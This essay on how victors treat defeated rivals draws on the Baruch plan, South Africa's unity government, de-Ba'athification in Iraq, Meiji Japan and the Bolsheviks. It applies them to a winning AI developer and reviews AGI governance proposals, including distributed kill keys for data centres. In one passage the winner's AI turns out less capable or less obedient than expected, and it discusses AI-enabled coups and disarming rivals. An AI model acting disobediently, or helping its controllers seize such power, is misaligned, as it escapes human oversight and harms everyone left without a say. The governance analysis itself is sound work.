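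The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. It doubted that countries would keep a simple promise not to build bombs, or that inspectors could catch every violation. The authority would spread the plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, everyone would see it happen and the others would still have plants of their own. This is the best historical example of advisers to the leading country trying to give rivals real power instead of a promise, and several modern proposals for AI borrow from it.

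Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could block with its Security Council veto. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards.

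Each side was asking the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and stopped its own project while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have had the Americans destroy their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building some. Stalin also did not want to let foreign officials move freely around his country, or to join an authority in which America's friends would outvote him. The American navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, in the middle of the talks, which probably made agreement harder. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

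Historians still argue about whether Baruch ruined a good plan. His changes made the plan easier to refuse, but Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945 and expected it to succeed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. A rival that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept second place permanently. A rival with no hope of catching up with a superintelligence might accept a worse offer than Baruch's, but the winner would then have less reason to offer anything.

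### The scientists

People who work for a winner do not necessarily get a say in how it uses its advantage. In June 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control, and suggested first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer replied that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The Chicago group had little to bargain with, since its laboratory had already done most of what the army wanted from it.

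The scientists did much better that autumn. The War Department backed a bill that would have given officers a large part in running atomic energy. Scientists from several laboratories organised, went to Washington and lobbied against it. Congress eventually put the work under a commission of five civilians. The scientists won because the decision belonged to elected politicians, who wanted their expertise and admired them for the bomb, and because they had allies, including Truman. But they had no control over the rest of the Act, which also cut off their British colleagues.

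Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee from 1947 to 1952. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled it. Oppenheimer made enemies over this and other matters, and in June 1954 the commission voted four to one to deny him access to secrets, the day before his consulting contract expired. Its stated reasons were his character and left-wing associations, most of which officials had known about when they chose him to run Los Alamos. The government withdrew the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. A rival's research chief who joined a winner's advisory board could lose the seat just as easily once the board's advice became unwelcome.

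The knowledge Britain's scientists gained from their jobs was more lasting. William Penney worked at Los Alamos and then led the British bomb programme, where he could use what he remembered even though the American law could stop new information from reaching him. Klaus Fuchs, who came with the same British mission, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, so including a rival's people also gave the secret to a third country. Staff who joined the winning AI developer might learn much less that they could use elsewhere, particularly if an AI had done the research and nobody could run the resulting system without the winner's chips.

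After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave German specialists jobs but no authority. The United States brought over about 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians. Wernher von Braun and his rocket team started on army contracts, under military supervision, with no say in how the army used the missiles. In October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 specialists east in a single operation, most of them without a real choice. Von Braun did become influential in the American space programme after about 15 years, because he knew how to build large rockets and few Americans did.

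Germany's nuclear physicists were much less in demand. The Allies held ten leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, an English country house. They had not built a working reactor, and the Americans had little to learn from them. The British sent them back to Germany in January 1946. A developer with superintelligence would probably also see little to learn from its rivals' researchers, unless the rivals had solved some problem, perhaps in safety, that its own AI had not.

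## What political victors did with the defeated

The Allies sent the German physicists at Farm Hall home because they neither needed nor feared them. A new government, however, usually needs the old regime's officials, who know how to run the ministries, and fears its soldiers, who still have weapons or can find some. It therefore has to decide quickly what to do with both groups.

Four winners made this decision in very different ways:

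| Winner | Loser | Vote | Stake or job |
|---|---|---|---|
| African National Congress, South Africa, 1994 | National Party, which had run apartheid | Cabinet seats and a deputy presidency, for two years | Officials kept their jobs and pensions |
| American-led coalition, Iraq, 2003 | Ba'ath Party and the army | None | Senior members lost both; most other soldiers got an allowance |
| Two regional domains, Japan, 1868 | The shogun's government | None as a group, though some individuals became ministers | Jobs for people with rare skills, incomes for the lords |
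| Bolsheviks, Russia, 1917 | Other socialist parties | Seven government seats for one splinter party, for three months | Some posts in the secret police and the local councils |

### Why the ANC offered to share

The National Party had governed South Africa since 1948 under apartheid, which denied the black majority a vote. By 1992 it was negotiating with the African National Congress (ANC), which expected to win any free election. Joe Slovo, the chairman of the Communist Party and a former chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing, nevertheless suggested sharing power for a while. He told Carlin that his motive was "purely selfish" (*ANC radical softens his line*, 1992).

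Slovo reasoned that neither side would surrender at the negotiating table because neither had won the fighting. He added that even with 70% of the vote, the ANC would hold office without controlling the state, because the civil servants, judges, soldiers and policemen would be the same people after the election as before. He thought most of them were racists by upbringing but cared mainly about their pensions. So he proposed sharing the cabinet for three to five years, guaranteeing the officials' jobs and granting amnesties where necessary. Under his proposal, the minority would not be able to paralyse the government.

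The ANC could not simply replace these officials because, as We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* notes, it had no civil service of its own ready to take over, and Slovo preferred working with the old one to being sabotaged by it. Some of his comrades were appalled. One critic, quoted in Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa*, warned that repressive armies are emboldened by lenient treatment. Slovo replied that he too rejected permanent power-sharing (rules that guarantee former opponents offices, vetoes, forces or territory after a conflict) and wanted only a temporary version.

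### What the old rulers got

Under the interim constitution that South Africa adopted before its April 1994 election (Republic of South Africa, 1993), any party with at least 20 of the National Assembly's 400 seats could claim cabinet posts in proportion to its seats. The ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and the Inkatha Freedom Party 43, and no other party reached 20. The constitution allowed for 27 ordinary ministers. Dividing the three parties' 377 seats by 28, one more than the number of posts, gives about 13.5 seats per minister, which entitled the ANC to 18 posts, the National Party to six and Inkatha to three.

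A party with 80 seats could also name a deputy president, and the National Party named its leader, F. W. de Klerk, until then the country's president. The party could have named him even with fewer than 80 seats, because if only one party reached that threshold, the two largest parties were each entitled to name a deputy president.

The drafters limited what these offices could do. President Nelson Mandela had to decide most matters "in consultation with" the cabinet, which meant that the cabinet had to agree. But the cabinet reached agreement by its own procedures, and two thirds of its ordinary ministers belonged to the ANC. Mandela had to allocate ministries "after consultation with" the other leaders, which meant only that he had to listen to them in good faith. If they couldn't agree, he decided which ministry the National Party got and de Klerk decided who ran it. The losers thus took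 part in cabinet decisions and ran departments, but they couldn't stop anything the ANC was determined to do.

Their officials got firmer guarantees. All public employees kept their jobs, and nobody's pensionable salary could fall below its old level except for unfitness or incapacity. The drafters also let a commission led by a judge undo improper promotions and contracts made between April 1993 and September 1994, in case the outgoing government used its last months to reward its friends.

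South Africa's new army combined the old one with the liberation movements' fighters and the forces of the homelands (territories that apartheid had set aside for black South Africans). Fighters lost their automatic places in the new army if their movement boycotted the first election, which gave armed groups a reason to take part.

### Two years instead of five

People expected South Africa's unity government to last until 1999, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Powersharing Transitional Government*. On 9 May 1996, the day after parliament adopted a permanent constitution, de Klerk announced that his party would leave at the end of June. The new constitution did not permanently guarantee cabinet posts for minorities. De Klerk told reporters that the ANC was acting "as if they no longer need multi-party government", according to the Los Angeles Times' *De Klerk to Pull Party Out of S.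 African Government*.

The ANC hadn't broken the main terms of the deal. *Annexure B*, the part of the new constitution on the transition, let the deputy presidents stay until 30 April 1999. The National Party gave up three more years of guaranteed office because it had concluded that the office was worth little. According to South African History Online, Roelf Meyer, one of the party's ministers, complained that Mandela had appointed Trevor Manuel as finance minister and merely informed de Klerk. If so, Mandela ignored a duty to consult, though he would have had the last word anyway because Manuel belonged to the ANC. The National Party had also lost the finance ministry itself. One of its members held the post when the unity government took office, followed by a banker without a party and then Manuel.

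De Klerk gave another explanation in a letter printed in the World Bank's *President Wolfensohn* (1996), a set of briefing papers for the bank's president. He wrote that the party could not remain both a partner in government and the main opposition, and that the ANC's ministers now had the experience to continue alone. He also expressed full confidence in the government's economic policies. Mandela was similarly gracious in *Mandela Statement on NP's Withdrawal* (1996), saying that a mature democracy needed an opposition outside government. Both men had good reasons to sound calm, since the currency was falling and investors were watching. Still, de Klerk's remark about experience closely fits Slovo's reasoning, since the ANC had needed the old rulers while it learned to govern, which it did quickly.

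The National Party had also been losing bargaining power. The ANC lacked the two-thirds majority in parliament it needed to pass the permanent constitution, so the National Party's votes mattered until 8 May. But the party could not demand much even before then, because the interim constitution provided for a referendum if parliament deadlocked. The referendum needed only 60% to pass, and the ANC had won 63% in 1994.

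Voters then deserted the National Party. It allied with the liberal opposition, fell out with it, and made a pact with the ANC in 2001. In 2004 it won 1.65% of the vote. That year its leader, Marthinus van Schalkwyk, became minister of environmental affairs and tourism and called on his remaining colleagues to join the ANC with him. Mail & Guardian's *How ANC plotted NP's death* (2004) describes a six-year ANC campaign to bring about the party's end, partly by offering its leaders offices. A winner can use a government office to separate a rival's leader from the people he is supposed to represent.

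### The protection that outlasted the seats

The officials did better than the politicians, though their protection was temporary too. Naidoo's *Assessing Racial Redress in the Public Service* quotes an estimate that white people held more than 94% of senior public service posts before 1994. In 1995 the government set a target for black South Africans to hold half of all management posts by 1999. The constitution protected officials' salaries and pensions until parliament changed the law, but it did not promise promotions. The government could therefore change who ran the ministries over several years without dismissing everybody at once.

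White South Africans also had a protection that did not depend on holding office. Before the election, the negotiators agreed on principles that any permanent constitution had to satisfy, and created a Constitutional Court to check whether it did. Four of the court's eleven judges had to come from the existing judiciary. In September 1996, more than two months after the National Party left the government, the court rejected the constitution parliament had passed. It wanted a stronger bill of rights and more power for the provinces, and parliament made the changes.

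The losers had settled these terms while they still governed, and left enforcement to people who would stay in place after they had gone. But the court had no army. It succeeded because the ANC chose to obey it, partly because the ANC wanted a state where governments obey courts, and partly because it had a currency to defend and foreign investors to attract. A developer with superintelligence might share the ANC's principles, but it would have much less reason to worry about investors.

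### Exclusion in Iraq

In Iraq, the United States and its allies defeated Saddam Hussein's army in about three weeks in the spring of 2003. They had not negotiated with the old regime and saw no need to. On 16 May the Coalition Provisional Authority (2003), which governed the country for the next year, ordered the "de-Ba'athification" of Iraqi society. It cited the abuses of the ruling Ba'ath Party, Iraqis' fear that party networks would survive in the administration, and the danger to its troops. The order removed everyone in the party's four highest ranks from public employment. It also removed any full party member from the top three layers of management in each ministry, university and hospital.

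A week later, a second order dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services, putting several hundred thousand men out of work. The Coalition Provisional Authority denied senior party members any payment, including pensions, and presumed that every officer ranked colonel or above was a senior party member unless he could show otherwise. After former soldiers protested in Baghdad, the Authority agreed in June to pay most of them a monthly allowance. It still paid nothing to the senior officers, who knew best how to organise an armed group.

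An insurgency began that summer, and former officers joined it, bringing skills and weapons. A few years later, some of them held high positions in the group that became Islamic State. Slovo had feared this kind of response from officials and soldiers with nothing left to lose.

It is harder to say how much of the violence the two orders caused. Paul Bremer, who signed them, argued that the army had already dissolved itself when its conscripts went home, and that recalling its mostly Sunni officers would have alarmed the Shia and the Kurds, who together formed a large majority. His argument has some merit, and an occupier with too few troops, open borders and looted arms depots would probably have faced an insurgency anyway. But the absence of conscripts doesn't explain why the administrators also refused to pay the colonels, when paying them would have cost much less than fighting them.

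In December 2003, Bremer handed the de-Ba'athification policy to the Iraqi Governing Council, whose members included exiles and opponents of the old regime, according to the Coalition Provisional Authority's *De-Ba'athification* (2003). The Council applied the policy more widely than he had intended. A winner that lets the losers' personal enemies decide how the losers are treated should expect them to be treated more harshly. Something similar might happen in AI if a government took over the winning developer and let its executives decide what happens to their competitors.

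South Africa and Iraq differ in many ways besides their treatment of the old regime, so comparing them can't settle how much inclusion matters. In South Africa the old rulers had agreed to an election, while in Iraq foreigners had invaded. But the comparison does illustrate how a winner's view of its own strength affects what it offers the defeated. Slovo thought the ANC was too weak to govern without its enemies, whereas the Americans had just won easily and thought they could manage without theirs.

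### Jobs without a share of power in Japan

In January 1868 soldiers from Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains in south-western Japan, overthrew the shogun's government in the name of the Emperor Meiji. Leaders from the two domains ran the country for the next generation. Between 1885 and 1898 every prime minister came from one of them, apart from a court noble who filled in for two months.

They nevertheless hired many of the shogun's people. Katsu Kaishū, who had negotiated the surrender of the shogun's capital, later became navy minister. They even hired Enomoto Takeaki, who had sailed off with the best of the shogun's warships, helped to set up a separate government on the northern island of Hokkaido and surrendered only in 1869. The general who defeated Enomoto pleaded for him to be spared. Enomoto spent about three years in prison, then negotiated a border treaty with Russia and later became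 navy minister and foreign minister.

Enomoto had studied naval science and international law in the Netherlands, and few people in Japan knew either. The new rulers gave him and others like him important work because of their skills. They did not give the shogun's followers as a group any right to a share of the offices, so each of these men, even in the cabinet, served only as long as the ruling group wanted him.

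Japan's Meiji government treated the lords more generously than the samurai. When it abolished the domains in 1871, it let each lord keep a tenth of his domain's revenue as personal income. There were fewer than 300 lords, and they gave up their territories without a fight. The samurai, the hereditary warriors below them, numbered more than a million with their families. Their stipends took up around a third of government revenue, and in 1876 the government replaced the stipends with bonds that paid most samurai far less.

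The largest revolt against the new order broke out the next year in Satsuma, one of the two domains that had won. Its leader, Saigō Takamori, was the general who had accepted Katsu's surrender of the capital. The defeated side had mostly accepted its place by then, and the main danger came from former winners who had an army, a grievance and a popular commander. The government's conscripts took about eight months to beat them.

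### A coalition that lasted three months

The Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd in November 1917 without the support of most Russians. In elections that month, they won about a quarter of the vote, while the Socialist Revolutionaries, who were strong among the peasants, won around 40%. The railway workers' union threatened to stop the trains unless all the socialist parties formed a government together. Lenin did not want that, but he wanted allies in the countryside, and in December he brought in the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, who had just broken away from the main party. They got seven government posts, including agriculture and justice.

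The new partners had a real share in decisions and tried to use it to restrain the Bolsheviks. Isaac Steinberg, the justice commissar, wanted the new secret police to answer to the courts. He mostly failed, because the Bolsheviks had a majority in the government and the secret police reported to people who agreed with them. In January 1918 his party supported the closure of the elected assembly, the only other body that could have limited Bolshevik power.

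The Left Socialist Revolutionaries resigned in March over the peace treaty with Germany, though they kept posts in the local councils and the secret police. In July they assassinated the German ambassador to restart the war, and a secret police detachment under one of their members took up arms. Loyal troops crushed the revolt within two days. The Bolsheviks then expelled the party from the councils and ruled alone.

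Lenin may have seen the partners only as a convenience and would have got rid of them anyway, or they may have given up a useful position by resigning and then rebelling. Either way, the Bolsheviks could take back everything the partners had gained. The partners had also helped to close the one institution that might have protected them, because it was then full of their rivals. A developer that joined the winner's committee could make the same mistake by helping to shut out a third competitor.

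### Dangers inside and outside the government

Four cases can suggest why winners share power, but they are too few to show how often sharing works. To measure that, political scientists have assembled data on hundreds of rulers, wars and settlements.

Sharing power with rivals gives them a chance to remove the ruler from within. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, and public pressure for democracy removed another 30. These raw counts exclude rulers who died in office or left according to the rules, and they don't measure how risky it is to include any particular rival. Still, they would give a winning developer more reason to worry about members of its own governing committee than about the companies it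 had beaten.

Excluding the defeated from power can also be dangerous. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), by Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min, found that ethnic groups excluded from government were more likely to start a rebellion in a given year, especially if they had recently lost power, were large or had fought before. It used regressions based on experts' judgements of which groups had access to government in each country from 1946 to 2005. The founders of a losing AI company would also have recently lost power, but they would be a small group and would usually have no history of armed conflict.

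Philip Roessler's *The Enemy Within* (2011) examined both dangers together, using similar data on sub-Saharan Africa since independence. When a ruler pushed an ethnic group out of government, its members became less likely to carry out a coup and more likely to start a civil war. Many rulers accepted the risk of war because a rebellion starts far from the capital and may take years to reach it, whereas a coup can be over within hours. Roessler also found that rulers were more likely to purge the groups that had helped them take power than other groups in government. These allies had the contacts and soldiers to seize power again. His evidence comes from weak states where personal ties mattered more than formal offices, so it applies best to a winner that is accountable to no one.

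If these results carried over to AI developers, a rival that helped the winner could expect less gratitude than it hoped for, because the more useful it had been before the victory, the more dangerous it would tend to be to the winner afterwards.

Some dictators share power for decades. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), by Boix and Svolik, explains how. A dictator's allies usually can't see what he is doing, so when their share shrinks, they can't tell whether he is cheating them or there is just less to go round. They may then rebel even though he hasn't cheated them. Regular meetings of a council, party or legislature give them better information, which prevents some of these mistaken rebellions and so benefits the dictator too. But these institutions restrain him only if their members could remove him, so they stop working when he becomes much stronger than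 the members.

Boix and Svolik found support for this in data on dictators since the Second World War, who tended to stay in power longer if they ruled with a legislature. The pattern doesn't prove that the legislature kept them there, since a dictator who already feels secure may be more willing to have one. The theory fits the Bolshevik case well. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries attended the meetings and knew what the secret police was doing, but they weren't strong enough to act on what they knew.

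### Which guarantees kept the peace

The commitment problem arises at the end of a civil war because the rebels have to give up their weapons and come out of hiding, after which the government can arrest them. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter compared the wars of 1940 to 1990 and found that 55% of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20% of civil wars did. The two sides in a civil war often agreed on terms and then went back to fighting. Agreements generally held if an outside power guaranteed everyone's safety while they disarmed, and generally collapsed otherwise. Walter studied only a few dozen civil wars, and outsiders may have chosen to guarantee the settlements that already looked most likely to last.

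A rival developer that handed over its chips would be disarming, much like one side in a civil war. In civil wars, the peace was usually guaranteed by a foreign state or the United Nations, which had soldiers on the ground and did not fear either side. It is not clear who could enforce an agreement against a developer with superintelligence.

Peace tended to last longer after negotiated civil war settlements that divided more kinds of power, according to Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie's *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003). The paper covers 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. It counts how many of four kinds of power (political, military, territorial and economic) each settlement divided, and estimates how the risk of renewed war changed over time. With only 38 cases, a handful of unusual countries could have produced much of the result. The method also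 treats a few seats in parliament as equal to half the army.

In *From Words to Deeds* (2008), Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson examined which promises the parties to 83 peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2004 had carried out. Peace was more likely to last where the parties had carried out military or territorial promises, such as merging the armies or giving a region its own government. Carrying out political promises, such as appointing former rebels as ministers, made no clear difference.

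Jarstad and Nilsson explain their finding by arguing that a government gives up little when it grants cabinet seats, so the seats are weak evidence of its intentions. Mixing the other side's soldiers into the army is a larger concession and hard to reverse, so a government that planned to cheat would avoid it. Cabinet seats may still help to get an agreement signed, but the finding is evidence against the idea that a place on the winner's board would be enough. For a rival AI developer, the closest equivalent to an army or a region would be computing power that it continued to control.

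### Deals go to losers who can still fight

A winner is more likely to offer a deal to a strong loser than to a weak one, and a strong loser is more likely to start fighting again whatever it gets. This complicates every comparison between sharing power and not sharing it.

Suppose that 50 of 100 civil wars end with strong losers and 50 with weak ones, and that the winners share power with 40 of the strong losers and 5 of the weak. Suppose also that sharing power has no effect, so 40% of strong losers and 10% of weak ones return to war with or without a deal. War will resume in about 37% of the cases with a deal and 15% of those without one. Comparing only these two rates would make power-sharing appear to cause war, although the difference comes from the losers' strength.

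In *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars* (1995), Roy Licklider found that about half of the negotiated settlements since 1945 had broken down into renewed war, compared with roughly 15% of military victories. Many of those victories ended long and terrible wars, and some of the losers did not fight again because they were dead or in exile, so it would be rash to conclude that winners should crush their opponents. But the figures do show that excluding the defeated often works for a winner whose victory is complete.

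Selection can also work in the other direction, because moderate leaders who already trust each other somewhat are more likely to sign an ambitious agreement, and they might have kept the peace without one. Slovo and de Klerk both wanted a settlement, and South Africa's peaceful transition may owe more to that than to six cabinet posts. Hartzell and Hoddie avoid one form of this problem by comparing settlements only with each other, but their results therefore cover only wars in which both sides were strong enough to make a settlement worth signing.

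Almost all the evidence on the effects of power-sharing comes from cases where the losers could still fight. That seriously limits how well it applies to AI, because a winner with superintelligence might face losers who can't fight back.

### Whether the costs of exclusion would return

Each winner that shared power did so because it needed something only the losers could supply. The ANC needed people to run the ministries and not sabotage them, Japan's new rulers needed naval officers and diplomats, and the Bolsheviks needed support in the countryside. A developer with superintelligence might be able to run more copies of its system as administrators and diplomats. Excluded rivals could still leak secrets, go to court or offer their services to another government, but these methods work slowly, and they work best against a winner that still depends on the law and public opinion.

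The dangers of including people might shrink too. An insider can carry out a coup only if guards, soldiers or clerks follow him, and a winner whose AI did their work could be as safe from its committee as from its former competitors. The rulers Roessler studied had to choose between the risks of including rivals and the risks of excluding them. A winner that faced neither could treat its rivals however it liked, and statistics on rulers who feared for their survival would be very little help in predicting its choice.

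The winning developer could also be wrong about how safe it was. The administrators in Baghdad had overwhelming military superiority but overestimated how much it would help them police the streets. A developer might similarly exclude its competitors because it believed its AI could handle any trouble, then find the AI less capable or less obedient than expected. By then it would have made enemies of some of the few people able to help. A cautious winner would therefore stay on good terms with its rivals' researchers for a while, even if it expected never to need them.

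Money would probably be the easiest thing to give rivals. Japan's government let a few hundred lords keep large incomes but cut payments to the samurai because there were too many to afford. The leading AI developers employ only some thousands of researchers each. A company rich enough to dominate the economy could easily afford to pay them all generously for life, so it wouldn't have the usual reason for cancelling a pension.

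## Proposed institutions and the place they give to rivals

A pension from the winning developer is worth more to its rivals if someone can make the winner keep paying it. Several researchers have designed institutions that might do this, among other things. Their proposals focus mostly on citizens, governments and safety and seldom mention the losing companies, so readers have to infer from the rules what a losing founder, investor or researcher would get.

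### A company that anyone can buy into

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI with ordinary companies and letting people all over the world buy shares in them. Governments would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, AGI Corp, whose shares foreign governments can also buy, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. He also describes a version with several companies and doesn't choose between the two.

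AGI Corp might have three classes of share, with one vote for each Class A share, 10 for each Class B share and 1,000 for each Class C share. Anyone could buy Class A. Class B and Class C might be limited to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, and some Class C shares could go to founders. Bostrom chose the numbers for illustration, but they strongly affect who controls the company. Suppose AGI Corp has 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B and 10 Class C, and each earns the same profit. The owners of the Class C shares would then get 1% of the profits and about 85% of the votes.

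A losing company's owners could buy shares on the market, or AGI Corp could buy their company and pay them in shares. Bostrom imagines the US government waiving antitrust law for such purchases and making it harder for AGI Corp's competitors to get advanced chips. The owners would therefore be selling under pressure, like the Cleveland refiners in 1872. If they received 100 of the Class A shares, they would get 10% of the profits but less than 1% of the votes. A founder who held out for one Class C share would have ten times as many votes as those 100 shares combined. Researchers would get whatever jobs AGI Corp offered, and could buy Class A shares with their savings.

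The main threat to these shares is the American government, which could nationalise AGI Corp or tax away its profits. Bostrom wants to deter it from doing either. AGI Corp could put data centres in several countries, and foreign governments could hold digital keys needed to run the American ones. For example, nine countries might each send a regular signal, and the data centres would stop if fewer than four signals arrived. Shutting them down would then take at least six countries acting together. Bostrom also expects powerful people who own shares to defend everyone's property to protect their own.

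Poor people can't buy many shares. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse, and compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8% of the world's people. This is a fair point about money, but it has little bearing on control, because a few Class C shares could outweigh everything the public owns.

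A harder problem is that AGI Corp's chief executive might ignore the shareholders once AI did the company's work. Bostrom answers that the government could still intervene, and that he designed the model for the period before full superintelligence. After that, he thinks people may need quite different institutions and could ask superintelligent advisers to help design them. Nobody has written the terms of such a change, so a rival's shares might not survive it.

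The shares given to rivals might not need to be large. Bostrom points out that if one slightly generous person had 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everybody alive could have about ten solar systems. But some people mainly want to have more than others or to be in charge, and ten solar systems would not make up for losing.

### A share of very large profits

Most people would own no shares in AGI Corp. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are enormous compared with the world economy. A company might sign because it expects never to make such profits, and if it did, it would still be very rich after giving part of them away.

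Suppose the threshold is 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year, and the company gives away half of its profits above that. With profits of $3.2 trillion, it would give away $1 trillion, or about $125 per person if everyone in the world got an equal share. A losing founder, his investors and his staff would each get the same $125, but none of them would get a vote or a job.

Companies could instead write a clause that pays part of the money to the signatories that lose the race. This would be closer to the mutual insurance that makes sense in the race models, though less popular with the public. Either clause would be better as a contract than as a pledge, because a company couldn't cancel a contract alone. The company could still persuade the other party to change it, as OpenAI did with Microsoft and the AGI clause.

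A winner could also avoid paying without breaking the contract. It might use its AI to build factories and data centres for itself instead of selling services, and so report hardly any profit. One remedy would be for the company to hand over shares at the start, as Anthropic has pledged to do with 5% of its own. The recipients would then own part of whatever the company became, though the people in control could still decline to pay dividends.

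### A temporary coalition of countries

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how the first AGI project could come to govern the world. The project's managers decide whom the AI obeys. If the AI then improves itself fast enough, they would soon have superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage. They might automate 99% of the economy, disarm every army without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a competing system. Other people would then have power only if the project gave some back.

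MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its government has more force and can take it over. If that happened, the winning company's founders would also lose control, leaving them in much the same position as their rivals.

They don't want a company to get that far, because corporate boards weren't designed to exercise political power. If that is a serious possibility, they argue, it would be better for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project under rules that expire after a fixed number of years. The members would then negotiate a permanent arrangement with AI's help. Each member would have a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries. Fixing the number would prevent a country from gaining power by creating millions of digital citizens. If every country had the same number of votes, each of about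 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

The members of MacAskill and Hadshar's proposed coalition are countries, so a losing developer would have no seat. An OpenAI founder could influence the coalition's project by lobbying the US government or voting in American elections. The company's investors would depend on what the governments paid for it, and its researchers could apply to work for the project. People at a Chinese developer would be outside the coalition. MacAskill and Hadshar want outsiders to get large benefits and believable assurances that the coalition won't violate their countries' sovereignty. Otherwise those countries might steal the AI, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres.

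The expiry date is the weak point, because a coalition with superintelligence could decide to stay on, and it isn't clear who would stop it. MacAskill and Hadshar cite Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, whose members replaced their interim agreements of 1964 with permanent ones in 1973, giving other countries more influence and the United States less. But the American lead in communications satellites never gave the United States the power to disarm other countries. Sharing control among several governments would help more, since one that wanted to stay on would need the others to agree. As with the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, this would do less for outsiders.

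Bostrom doubts that governments could set up such a project in time. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that if a company gets there first, its government will probably take over anyway, in a hurry and without its allies.

### One merged laboratory

Proposals for a joint AI project, including the "Demis plan" that Altman described, usually follow the model of the physics laboratory CERN. CERN's member countries pay according to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN has a few thousand employees, but more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its machines while universities elsewhere pay their salaries.

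This would suit a losing developer's researchers, who could keep their employer and still work on the best system, at least while the work needed people. Founders and investors would do worse if governments owned the laboratory. CERN, for example, has no shareholders, and its council consists of national delegates. If the companies merged instead, the founders could negotiate for board seats and the investors would get shares in the new company. The members could change either arrangement later, so founders would want the right to block changes that affected them.

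Bostrom lists several difficulties with a CERN for AGI. It would be expensive and slow to set up, and current AI companies would have little reason to welcome it. Physicists at CERN can share everything they discover, but an AGI laboratory would have to prevent any of its staff, who would come from many countries, from stealing its models. Merging some developers also wouldn't stop the rest, just as Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union from creating its own satellite network, Intersputnik. To be the only project, the laboratory would need a binding agreement that nobody else would build AGI. Bostrom admits that countries might sign such an agreement for a jointly owned laboratory but not for an American company.

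The countries that are behind could also merge their efforts without waiting for the leader. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which researchers from Oxford and several European institutions helped to write, proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers" that would build frontier models together. It describes this as feasible and essential for protecting the members' sovereignty and economies. The partnership wouldn't have to ask the winner for a role, but it would need to catch up before the leader's AI began improving itself quickly, which becomes harder with each month of delay.

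### A project run from Washington

The United States could instead take over AGI development and absorb the companies, as some advocates of a new Manhattan Project want. The Constitution gives investors some protection by requiring the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. But a company that has just lost the race might have a very low market value, so its investors could receive more if the government acted earlier. A company could also stay private and work as a contractor. DuPont built and ran the plant that made plutonium for the first Manhattan Project in return for its costs and a fee of one dollar.

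Researchers on the project would need security clearances, which the government normally gives only to American citizens. Many researchers at American AI companies are citizens of other countries, so the project would turn away people its managers wanted, and those people would lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their ability. Officials can also easily revoke a clearance, as they did Oppenheimer's. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely question officials' decisions about them.

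A founder who joined the government project would answer to a chain of command that ends with the President, and could advise but not outvote anyone. The founder's staff would lose most of the leverage that OpenAI's employees had in 2023. As federal employees, they could not legally strike, and they would have no competitor to join if the project had absorbed every American developer.

The best argument for a government project is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Bostrom doubts that voters would have much control in practice. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Truman, then vice-president, learned about it only after Roosevelt died. A president is also better placed than any executive to carry out an AI-enabled coup. An openly debated project could be less secret, but the reasons for having one, above all keeping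 the technology from China, are also reasons for secrecy.

Bostrom notes that the government already controls defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. It is their main customer, places its own staff in their factories, and can block foreign investors. It could treat AI companies the same way. Founders and investors at a losing developer would then keep their company, but the government might stop buying from it.

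### AI 2040: several companies and no winner

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project has since proposed a way to avoid having a winner. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the United States and China agree to stop runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast.

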